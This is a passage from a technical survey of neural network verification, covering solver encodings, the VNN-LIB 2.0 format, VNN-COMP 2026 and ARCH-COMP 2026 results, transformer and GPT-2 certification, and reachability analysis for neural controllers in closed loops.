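3. Only one of the three can be true, so it must be c. The discs around A and B overlap, for example at (0.5, 0), and the solver returns this position.

This is the lazy SMT loop with a different theory solver. Convexity also helps to keep the clauses short. By Helly's theorem, any conflict among convex conditions on n real variables can be explained by at most n + 1 of them. For example, if a collection of discs in the plane has no common point, then some three or fewer of them already have none. For a system with a few continuous variables and hundreds of logical choices, the resulting clause is much shorter than one that repeats every choice, but the bound helps little for a network with thousands of inputs.

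The method lets a formula switch off a convex condition, as when an attacker controls a sensor, but not require the condition to be false, because the points that violate it may not form a convex set. The outside of a disc, for example, is not convex. The method can handle ReLUs, since each of their two cases is linear, but generally not sigmoids or products of two unknowns.

### Mixed-integer encodings

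Mixed-integer programming puts the choices and the numbers into one problem. For a ReLU with input h between −2 and 2 and output f, it uses a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

f ≥ 0 and f ≥ h

f ≤ 2a

f ≤ h + 2(1 − a)

If a = 1, the conditions force f = h, and if a = 0, they force f = 0. The number 2 is a "big M", a constant large enough that a condition has no effect when it shouldn't apply.

The solver begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The best choice of a then gives f ≤ 0.5h + 1, which is the upper line from bound propagation. The line is this tight only if M is chosen well. If we only know that h lies between −100 and 100, the line becomes 0.5h + 50, and the first upper limit on the small network's output rises from 3 to 101. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks, and Ladner and colleagues note that the tool first computes tight bounds on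 the neurons with α-CROWN.

A large M can also produce wrong answers. Numerical solvers typically accept a value within about 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. If M is a million, a = 0.00001 counts as "off" but lets the neuron's output reach 10.

A SAT solver does better on the sensor problem. To switch off sensor A's condition, a mixed-integer program would require the squared distance from A to be at most 1 + M·a. If the car can be anywhere within 100 metres, M must be about 10,000. The relaxation allows a, b and c to be fractions. Setting each to 0.001 enlarges every disc to a radius of 3.3 metres, and all three then overlap at (2, 0). This solution represents an attacker who controls 0.1% of each sensor, so it doesn't help the solver find which sensor is compromised. The SAT solver's clauses don't need M. Mixed-integer programming does better when the bounds are tight and the goal is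 to find the largest or smallest value of something, because each relaxation then gives a useful limit on the answer.

### Turning logic into optimisation

Another approach replaces the logical search with gradient descent. Zhang, Wu Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out of the Box*, represent true by −1 and false by +1, and turn each constraint into a polynomial that equals 0 if the constraint holds and 1 if it doesn't. For example, the clause (x1 or x2) fails only if both variables are false, so its polynomial is

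(1 + x1)(1 + x2) / 4

An optimiser then searches for values between −1 and 1 that make the polynomials sum to 0. If it finds them, rounding each variable to −1 or +1 gives a satisfying assignment.

For the unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the explanation of CDCL, the four polynomials add up to exactly 1 everywhere, which rules out the false solution that the linear relaxation accepted, with both variables halfway between true and false. The polynomials have no false solutions for values between true and false, but their sum is generally not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck. For example, if we drop the clause (not x1 or not x2), making both variables true satisfies the formula, but the gradient is zero when both are false, so an optimiser that starts there never moves. Starting elsewhere fixes this small example, but in a large formula, an optimiser stopping above 0 doesn't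 show whether a solution exists.

The polynomials are most useful for constraints that are awkward to write as clauses. Requiring an odd number of 50 variables to be true takes 2⁴⁹ clauses unless we add extra variables, but the polynomial is only (1 + x₁x₂…x₅₀)/2. Earlier versions of the method kept the variables between −1 and 1, which ruled out many standard optimisers. Zhang and colleagues remove this restriction by squaring each polynomial and adding a penalty for variable values other than −1 and 1. They prove that the penalty is unnecessary for "or" clauses, odd-number constraints and constraints that forbid all variables from being equal, but is needed for limits on how many variables may be true. In their tests, the penalty helped with these limits and hindered solving elsewhere. Adding optimisers such as Adam, which is standard for training neural networks, significantly improved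 the results of the best available combination of solvers.

*Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (Cen, Ebler and Fong, 2026) extends the idea to formulas that also contain linear inequalities over real variables. An inequality such as y ≤ 0 is either true or false, so a small change in y usually makes no difference and the gradient is zero. The paper's solver, FourierSMT, therefore adds random noise to y and averages the result. At y = 2, with a standard deviation of 1, the average is 0.95 on the scale where +1 means false. With a standard deviation of 4, it is 0.38, and the gradient towards smaller y is steeper. The solver starts with a lot of noise and gradually reduces it to return to the original inequality.

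In one test, FourierSMT solved all 100 random problems within 1,000 seconds each, while seven conventional SMT solvers together solved 50. This comparison favours FourierSMT, because the other solvers needed the problems translated into clauses, which could increase the number of variables from 2,000 to more than 130,000. On scheduling problems, where all solvers received the same encoding, FourierSMT still solved 20 problems that no other solver could, and on chip placement it solved 10 such problems. It was slower on small problems. FourierSMT ran on a GPU and the conventional solvers on CPUs, though the GPU made its gradient computation at most 6.7 times as fast.

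The main limitation of FourierSMT is that it can return only "sat" or "unknown". It could therefore be used to generate test scenes or find counterexamples, but it cannot prove a property. It also supports only linear inequalities, so it cannot handle a sigmoid or a squared speed.

### Bound propagation with constraints

GEAR is an optimiser that Zhou and colleagues built on bound propagation. It handles products, quotients, exponentials and trigonometric functions, and it can prove that no solution exists, but it accepts only continuous variables with bounded ranges.

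A general optimisation problem has constraints as well as a box of inputs, and bounds that ignore the constraints can be useless. Suppose we want the smallest x between 0 and 1 with x ≥ 0.5. If the solver only bounds x, every box containing 0 has a lower bound of 0, no matter how often the solver splits. GEAR adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does with its split conditions. In this example it bounds x + λ(0.5 − x) with λ ≥ 0, which can't exceed x wherever the constraint holds. With λ = 1 the expression equals 0.5 everywhere, so the lower bound matches the true minimum.

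The same method can rule out a whole box. For example, the constraints x − 0.4 ≤ 0 and 0.6 − x ≤ 0 each hold for some x between 0 and 1, but adding them gives 0.2 ≤ 0, which is false, so no x satisfies both. For nonlinear constraints, GEAR applies this test to the linear lower bounds from bound propagation, and it can test thousands of boxes at once. To find solutions, it runs a separate gradient-based search that starts from the points and multipliers of the lower-bound computation.

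Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems from two public collections, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem. GEAR solved 421, including 38 that the commercial solver Gurobi didn't. Gurobi solved 401, including 18 that GEAR didn't. GEAR also solved 16 problems that none of the six general-purpose global solvers in the comparison solved, and all 16 contain exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions.

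GEAR's lead is narrower than it looks, since the six other solvers together solved 427 problems, more than GEAR alone. GEAR ran on a high-end GPU and the others on a 16-thread CPU. On easy problems, GEAR took seconds, while the fastest of the others took hundredths of a second. GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables. Its advantage depends on more than bound propagation. The standard verification method solved none of the problems, because it only looks for counterexamples and doesn't keep the valid solutions it finds. Simplifying the problems and adding other routines on the CPU brought the total to 219, and a GPU search for solutions raised it to 269. Bounds that take the constraints into account added 97 more, and better relaxations and splitting rules added the last 55.

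Without Boolean variables, GEAR can't search through a controller's modes by itself. A SAT solver could in principle choose the modes and call GEAR to check the numerical conditions, as dReal does with interval constraint propagation. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Logical choices | Conditions on real numbers | Can prove that no solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-complete solving | Yes | Nonlinear, with bounded variables | Yes |
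| SAT solver with convex solver | Yes | Convex | Yes |
| Mixed-integer linear programming | Yes | Linear | Yes |
| FourierSMT | Yes | Linear | No |
| GEAR | No | Nonlinear, with bounded variables | Yes |

### Stating the question

Engineers also need a common format for mixed questions so that different engines read them the same way. Most network verifiers use VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so "unsat" means that the property holds. The network itself is in a separate ONNX file.

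VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also had no formal grammar, which led solvers to accept incompatible variants. Users could not specify which kind of numbers a network uses. The standard also had no precise definition of what a query means, so nobody could prove that a solver answers queries correctly.

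Version 2.0 fixes these faults. A query can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to neurons inside a network. Each array has a numeric type, so the braking network could receive an image and a speed as floating-point numbers and the road condition as an integer. But the format doesn't convert between types, and a single inequality can't combine an integer variable with a floating-point one. VNN-LIB defines what a query means but relies on the relevant version of ONNX to define how the network behaves, so it doesn't have to change whenever ONNX does. Roy and colleagues also checked the whole definition in Agda, a program for machine-checked proofs.

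Queries can combine inequalities with "and" and "or" and can multiply variables, but sine and exponential functions can only come from the network. Over the real numbers, Tarski's theorem therefore makes every query about ReLU networks decidable. Queries about sigmoid networks involve exponentials, for which decidability is still an open question.

Declaring several networks matters most for relational properties, which compare two or more runs. For example, a braking controller should never brake less hard because an obstacle is closer, and checking this takes two runs with different distances. Under version 1.0, engineers had to merge two copies of the network into one file before verification. The verifier then checked a different file from the one to be deployed, and it couldn't reuse bounds from one copy for the other. In version 2.0, a query can declare the second network as "equal-to"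 the first. It can also use "isomorphic-to" for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

Global robustness is another relational property. It requires any two similar inputs to produce similar outputs, whether or not they are close to a chosen example. For the small network, we can ask whether the output y can rise by more than 0.2 when x1 and x2 each change by at most 0.1. Bounding the two runs separately doesn't help, because y can be anywhere from 0 to 2 in each.

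Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, instead track the difference between the two runs at every neuron. Let Δ stand for the change from one run to the other. Then Δh1 = Δx1 + Δx2 and Δh2 = Δx1 − Δx2, and both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more, so its change is at most 0.5·Δh + 0.1. Adding the two bounds gives

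Δy ≤ Δx1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3

This isn't enough, so the verifier splits on the signs of the differences:

| Case | Upper bound on Δy | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Δh1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·Δh2 + 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Δh1 ≥ 0 and Δh2 ≤ 0 | Δh1 | 0.2 |
| Δh1 ≥ 0 and Δh2 ≥ 0 | 2·Δx1 | 0.2 |

The output therefore cannot rise by more than 0.2. An ordinary verifier would split on whether each ReLU is on in each run, so it would have four ReLUs to split on here instead of two differences.

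Fukuda and colleagues tested their verifier, SABRE, on 817 problems, including some on ACAS Xu and image networks. It solved more problems in less time than versions that split on individual neurons. It is not complete, because when a ReLU's input increases, its output may increase by the same amount, by less or not at all, and further splits on the differences cannot determine which.

Developers have adopted the new format quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version 2.0 specification, and that the tools could read most of them and fell back on version 1.0 for the rest. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next year.

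## How large a network can be verified today?

Verifiers have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, yet they fail on many queries about networks with only 70,000. Whether a verifier succeeds depends more on the size of the input region and the operations inside the network than on the number of parameters. VNN-COMP provides the best evidence for this because its organisers run all the tools on the same queries.

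### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The organisers ran them on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Each team could choose a machine with many processor cores or one with fewer cores and a GPU. Ten of the tools ran on a machine with a 24 GB GPU.

A tool earns 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Speed within the time limit doesn't matter. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes a benchmark with 12 instances count as much as one with 1,080.

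The regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits cases:

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
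| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it missed, 199 belong to six image-classification benchmarks. The ACAS Xu networks, on which Reluplex sometimes ran for hours or days in 2017, are no longer a challenge. Three tools solved all 186 queries, usually within a few seconds each.

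The totals don't show how much the tools improved in a year. The regular track had only 16 benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and the organisers are still considering a set of benchmarks to measure progress from year to year.

### How much a simple baseline solves

SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if neither proves the property. It solved 46% of the instances on a machine without a GPU.

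SuperSimple's attack found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but the tool found only 27% as many proofs, and 31 of its proofs are the suspicious ones on the SAT ReLU benchmark. Branch and bound and the other refinements in the leading tools therefore help mainly with finding proofs.

SuperSimple's results vary widely between benchmarks. On networks that classify malware, it solved 149 of 150 instances. Ladner and colleagues suggest that benchmarks this easy are of little use for comparing modern verifiers. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which use small colour photographs, SuperSimple proved none of the queries. The benchmarks' proposers had filtered out queries that CROWN can prove by itself, which more or less guaranteed this result.

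### Why the solved share overstates what verifiers can do

Nearly a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each. Without this benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%, PyRAT's to 71% and SuperSimple's to 32%.

Competitors also help to set the benchmarks. At least 13 of the 24 come from teams that entered a tool, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. α,β-CROWN did worse on its own team's benchmarks, solving 85% of the instances there and 97% elsewhere. The team had deliberately removed easy queries from several of its benchmarks.

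A more serious problem is that proposers simplify networks until current tools can handle them. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and use a simpler form of normalisation than usual. The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. For a benchmark on database indexes, the proposers trained one large network to replace a tree of smaller ones, because verifiers could not easily handle the switch between them. The solved share is therefore measured on networks already adapted for verification.

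Developers can also tune their tools to the benchmarks. For NNV, which came fifth, the developers vary their approach by benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. An engineer with a new network can't count on having a tool tuned to it. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

Finally, many input regions are tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves slightly. Typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, far less than a real robot's camera will shake. The three best tools solved 99 of the 100 instances.

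### Why parameter count misleads

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The smallest networks on which the leading tools still failed often are two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The table compares them with three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
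|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 76.2% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% | 31.5% |

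A large network can be easy to verify if little can change inside it. VGG-16's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, but each one depends on a patch of only 3 by 3 pixels. Changing one pixel affects 576 of these neurons, so the verifier can treat the others as constants. The change spreads in later layers, but most neurons there stay on or off as before.

The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 queries, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. These queries are enough to show that α,β-CROWN can load and process a network of this size, but not that the network is robust in general.

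The lattice networks have just two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. Many of their weights are also zero. The image generators produce pictures of a car at a requested distance, and a second network then estimates the distance from the picture. Some of the generators also contain transformers, but they have only five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries, eight of them with proofs.

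The comparison with the last two rows is not entirely fair, because their proposers removed queries that CROWN could prove easily, and the success rate on unfiltered images would be higher. Even so, the vision transformers are weak classifiers by current standards, with about 60% accuracy on ten classes. Their queries allow each colour value to change by 1/255 of its range, one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and the tools had 100 seconds per query.

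The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries and received full marks, but this result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's proposers had removed images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and no other tool proved more than 123 of the 200 queries.

### Why transformers are harder

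A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes three lists of numbers for each patch, called its query, key and value. It multiplies one patch's query by another patch's key to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the values. This mechanism is called attention.

In a ReLU network, the verifier only has to multiply changing quantities by fixed weights. In attention, both factors depend on the input. To see the effect, suppose a network multiplies the two sums from the small network, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2:

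h1·h2 = x1² − x2²

For inputs between −1 and 1, this product lies between −1 and 1. But a verifier that uses only the bounds −2 and 2 on each of h1 and h2 can show only that the product lies between −4 and 4. The standard linear upper bounds on a product still allow 4 when x2 = 0.

Splitting helps less than with ReLUs because, as with the sigmoid, it never makes the product exactly linear. Halving the ranges of both h1 and h2 produces four cases and reduces the largest error of the linear bounds from 4 to 1. Softmax adds exponentials and a division, which need their own approximations, and errors carry over from each layer to the next.

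### Language models

Language models use the same attention mechanism in much larger networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a method based on zonotopes to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks. The method checks whether the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly.

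GPT-2 scores each of 50,257 possible tokens. The method uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Computing it for every token would take too long, so the method builds its zonotope for a limited number of them.

At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 text samples. Reducing the safety multiplier from 2.0 to 1.5 raised this to 54%, but some of the certificates were wrong. With the larger multiplier, no wrong certificates appeared in 450 tests on GPT-2 and on BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters. This is encouraging, but a sound verifier doesn't need experiments to set its safety margin, so the 40% is not comparable with the proofs in VNN-COMP.

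The small size of the input region is also a limitation. A language model represents each word as a fixed point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a region this small around that point probably contains no other word. The result would then cover small numerical disturbances but not synonyms or rephrased questions. The boxes in safeNLP at least contain real variants of each sentence.

Other groups are working on the same problem. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes to analyse language models. NeuralSAT's developers have proposed ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values inside large GPT models, which Ladner and colleagues list as related work. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny compared with the language models companies now deploy, so even a sound proof for it would be far from verifying one of those models.

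### Memory

A verifier needs much more memory than the network it checks. Writing each of 10,000 neurons as a weighted sum of 10,000 neurons in an earlier layer takes 100 million coefficients, or 400 MB at four bytes each. If the coefficients differ from case to case, processing 100 cases together takes 40 GB, more than the GPUs in VNN-COMP have. Convolutional networks need less because many coefficients are zero, but the saving shrinks as the verifier passes bounds back through more layers.

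Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations keep both the weights and the relaxation's coefficients on a single GPU. They adapt two methods used to train large models to the software behind α,β-CROWN. Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix multiplication across several GPUs. Fully sharded data parallelism stores part of the weights on each GPU and collects a layer's weights only when the computation reaches that layer.

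Both methods let a verifier process larger networks, but they don't tighten the bounds. For a deep transformer with a realistic input region, the verifier could therefore finish and still return a bound too loose to prove anything.

### Splitting a network into parts

Another way to handle a large network is assume-guarantee reasoning, which means verifying it in parts joined by contracts, as engineers do with large programs.

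In the small network, the first part could compute h1 and h2, and the second part the output y = max(0, h1) + max(0, h2). We again want to prove y ≤ 2.5. If the first part only guarantees that h1 and h2 are at most 2, the second part can output 4, so the proof fails. A better contract is:

h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2 and h1 + h2 ≤ 2

The first part satisfies the contract, since h1 + h2 = 2·x1. In the second part, y equals 0, h1, h2 or h1 + h2, depending on which ReLUs are on, so y is at most 2 under the contract. Neither check required analyzing the whole network.

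Finding the contract is hard. A contract that keeps every relationship between neurons can be as complicated as the first part of the network, while a weaker one can cause false alarms, such as h1 = h2 = 2 in this example, that the verifier has to recognise.

Still, this problem is easier in one way than the problem of the pedestrian detector's missing contract, because a condition on hidden neurons doesn't have to mean anything to people, so a program can search for it. If engineers later retrain only the second part, they can reuse the proof for the first. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by NeuralSAT's developers, presents a method of this kind.

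### A verifier written with AI

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did most of the work on Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the agent to create Vibecheck over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU.

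Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances and received no penalties. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, solved 1,378 in the regular track and came eleventh. Part of the gap arose because nnenum ran without a GPU. Vibecheck beat α,β-CROWN by one instance on TinyImageNet but fell behind on some of the hardest benchmarks, such as the binarised traffic-sign networks.

Verification tools suit this way of working unusually well. Researchers have published the main algorithms, and several strong verifiers are open source. Feedback is quick because a program can check a counterexample by running the network, and results from earlier competitions show which answer to expect on many queries. Public discussion of the benchmarks also began in April, and teams submitted their tools in July.

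Bak also brought a lot of experience, since he wrote nnenum and has long helped organise the competition. In two months of work with an AI agent, he produced a tool that nearly matched one built on years of research. This is good evidence that AI can now help an expert combine and reimplement known verification methods quickly, but much weaker evidence that AI can invent better ones, since the developers describe only the GPU branch-and-bound solver as possibly new.

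## What changes when the network controls a physical system?

A proof about a network alone covers a single pass from input to output. In a closed loop such as the braking system, a verifier has to track many cycles, including the car's motion between them, and any looseness in its bounds carries over into the range of inputs it must consider for the next cycle.

### Hybrid automata

The usual model of such a loop is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes and some continuous variables. In the definition Bryce and colleagues use, each mode has a flow, which is a set of differential equations for the variables, and an invariant, which must hold while the system stays in that mode. Each jump between modes has a guard that determines when the system may take it, and the jump can also change the variables.

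Here is a braking car with two modes, where d is the distance to an obstacle in metres and v is the speed in metres per second:

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | d falls at rate v, v stays constant | d ≥ 50 | to Brake when d ≤ 50 |
| Brake | d falls at rate v, v falls at rate 5 | v ≥ 0 | none |

Suppose the car starts in Cruise with v = 20 and d between 60 and 80. It starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle, takes 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop, and ends up 10 metres away. A run of the automaton lists the modes, the time spent in each, and the values of the variables when the car enters and leaves it. If d starts at 70, the car spends one second in Cruise and four in Brake.

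Other road users need their own automata. For ten pedestrians with three modes each, a single combined automaton would have 2 × 3¹⁰ = 118,098 modes. Bryce and colleagues avoid building it by encoding each automaton separately and adding constraints that force certain jumps to happen together.

Reachability is undecidable even for linear hybrid automata, where every variable changes at a constant rate within a mode and all guards are linear. The braking car is more complicated, since d changes at a varying rate. A linear hybrid automaton can store a whole number n as the value 1/2ⁿ and use modes with different rates to halve or double that value. With a few such variables it can simulate any computer program, so an algorithm for reachability could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

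One way around this is to check only a limited range of behavior. The encoding by Bryce and colleagues allows at most k jumps and a maximum time in each mode, and dReal searches for a violation within those limits. Another way is to compute an enclosure, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the system may really be able to reach them, or they may be among the extra states. Most tools for neural controllers compute enclosures over a limited time.

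### One control cycle

A neural controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds, and holds its output constant in between. For each cycle, the verifier does the following:

1. It takes a set that contains every possible state at the start of the cycle.
2. It encloses the network's outputs for all states in this set, using bound propagation or zonotopes, for example.
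3. It encloses the physical motion under all these outputs until the next reading. This has to include the moments in between, because a collision can happen there too.
4. It uses the set of states at the end of the cycle as the starting set for the next one.

To see how errors build up, suppose the small network from the earlier examples brakes a car. The input x1 is the amount by which the car exceeds its target speed, and x2 is a second signal that halves in every cycle. The output y slows the car:

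new x1 = x1 − 0.25·y

new x2 = 0.5·x2

At the start, x1 is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 is between −0.1 and 0.1. Both ReLUs are on, so y = 2·x1, and the excess speed halves in every cycle. But if the verifier bounds the network and the car separately, it uses only the fact that y is between 1.8 and 2.2. It then calculates the upper limit on the new speed by combining the highest speed, 1.1, with the weakest braking, 1.8, although the network brakes hardest at the highest speed.

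| Cycles completed | True range of x1 | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.225 to 0.275 | 0.025 to 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.1125 to 0.1375 | −0.2125 to 0.4625 |

In each cycle, the true range halves in width while the enclosure grows 50% wider. After three cycles, the enclosure is 27 times as wide as the true range, and the verifier can no longer rule out that the car has dropped below its target speed.

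Splitting the starting range into four equal pieces gives a lowest limit of about 0.03 after three cycles, which shows that x1 stays positive. But each further cycle roughly triples the number of pieces needed for this proof, to about 6,600 after ten cycles. A system with several uncertain variables needs far more.

Preserving the connection between speed and braking is usually better. If the verifier passes along the formula y = 2·x1 instead of a range, the new speed is exactly 0.5·x1. Zonotopes can carry linear relationships like this one from cycle to cycle.

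Taylor models can also represent nonlinear relationships. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that covers the remaining error. Air drag, for example, grows with the square of the speed. If the speed is 20 + e, with e between −1 and 1, its square is 400 + 40e + e². A Taylor model of degree 1 keeps 400 + 40e and replaces e² with the interval from 0 to 1, while one of degree 2 keeps all three terms. A higher degree gives tighter enclosures but takes longer to compute.

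The shape the verifier uses to enclose the set matters too. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that contains it is √2 times as wide as the square. If the verifier draws a new box around the previous one after every turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square after eight turns, even though the true set is back where it started. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it here because it can turn with the set.

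### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its category for neural controllers, in which four tools were tested on 12 benchmarks on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes with nonlinear terms. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the motion, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals and polytopes (sets with flat sides).

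The adaptive cruise control benchmark is the closest to the braking car. A car follows another at a distance of 79 to 100 metres when the car in front suddenly slows down. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. For the next five seconds, or 50 control cycles, it must keep a safe distance of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. All four tools proved that it does, taking 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

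The table gives the time in seconds for each proof by the three tools that attempted most of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Unicycle (a simple car model) | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 | not verified |
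| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | smaller starting set only | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |

The number of state variables predicts difficulty poorly, as does the number of parameters in VNN-COMP. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range was a hundred times narrower. The airplane benchmark also has 12 variables, but it was easy because its controller violates the requirement, so the tools only had to find one simulation that violates it. CORA and JuliaReach then enclosed that simulation in a reachable set, because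 an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and doesn't prove a violation.

Nobody fully solved the spacecraft docking problem, although it has only four variables. Sasaki and colleagues blame its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The margin is also very thin, since the fastest allowed start has a speed of 0.396 and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403. Even a small error in the enclosure makes the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting velocities.

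The cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 cycles. CORA verified it only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

How developers train a controller can matter more than which tool they use to verify it. The two navigation controllers have the same structure, but developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one.

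The only benchmark with a substantial discrete part is VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system with nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The pilot can respond to an advisory with different accelerations, and the requirement covers all of them. But the tools always assumed either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together at that moment. A choice that keeps the aircraft farther apart at first could still lead to a worse advisory later, so these proofs don't establish the full requirement. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom algorithms for this benchmark because they don't support several controllers in discrete time.

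immrax attempted only five benchmarks, and it assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This changes the system. With continuous feedback, the single pendulum's controller violates a requirement that the other three tools proved for the sampled version.

Five tools took part in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*), and all but NNV returned in 2026. Those four settled essentially the same instances in both years, and the main change was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers remain tiny, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle larger networks in isolation, but in a control loop they have to bound the network's outputs again in every cycle.

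### Branch and bound over the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the branch-and-bound methods of network verifiers to the entire loop. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, makes one copy of the controller and the equations of motion for each cycle and joins the copies into one graph, much like the linked copies in bounded model checking. Bound propagation can then pass linear bounds from the last cycle back to the first. In the small braking example, this would give the exact result, x1/8, after three cycles.

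The equations of motion can contain terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER encloses each such term between two piecewise-linear surfaces over a grid. For bound propagation, it replaces these with two flat surfaces whose slopes it can optimise, as in α-CROWN. If the bounds are too loose, it can split a neuron or the range of a state variable in any cycle, not only at the start. It chooses the split with the largest estimated effect on the bound.

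By default, CLIPPER saves time by drawing a new box after every cycle. It uses the more precise bounds across several cycles only where the boxes are too loose for a proof.

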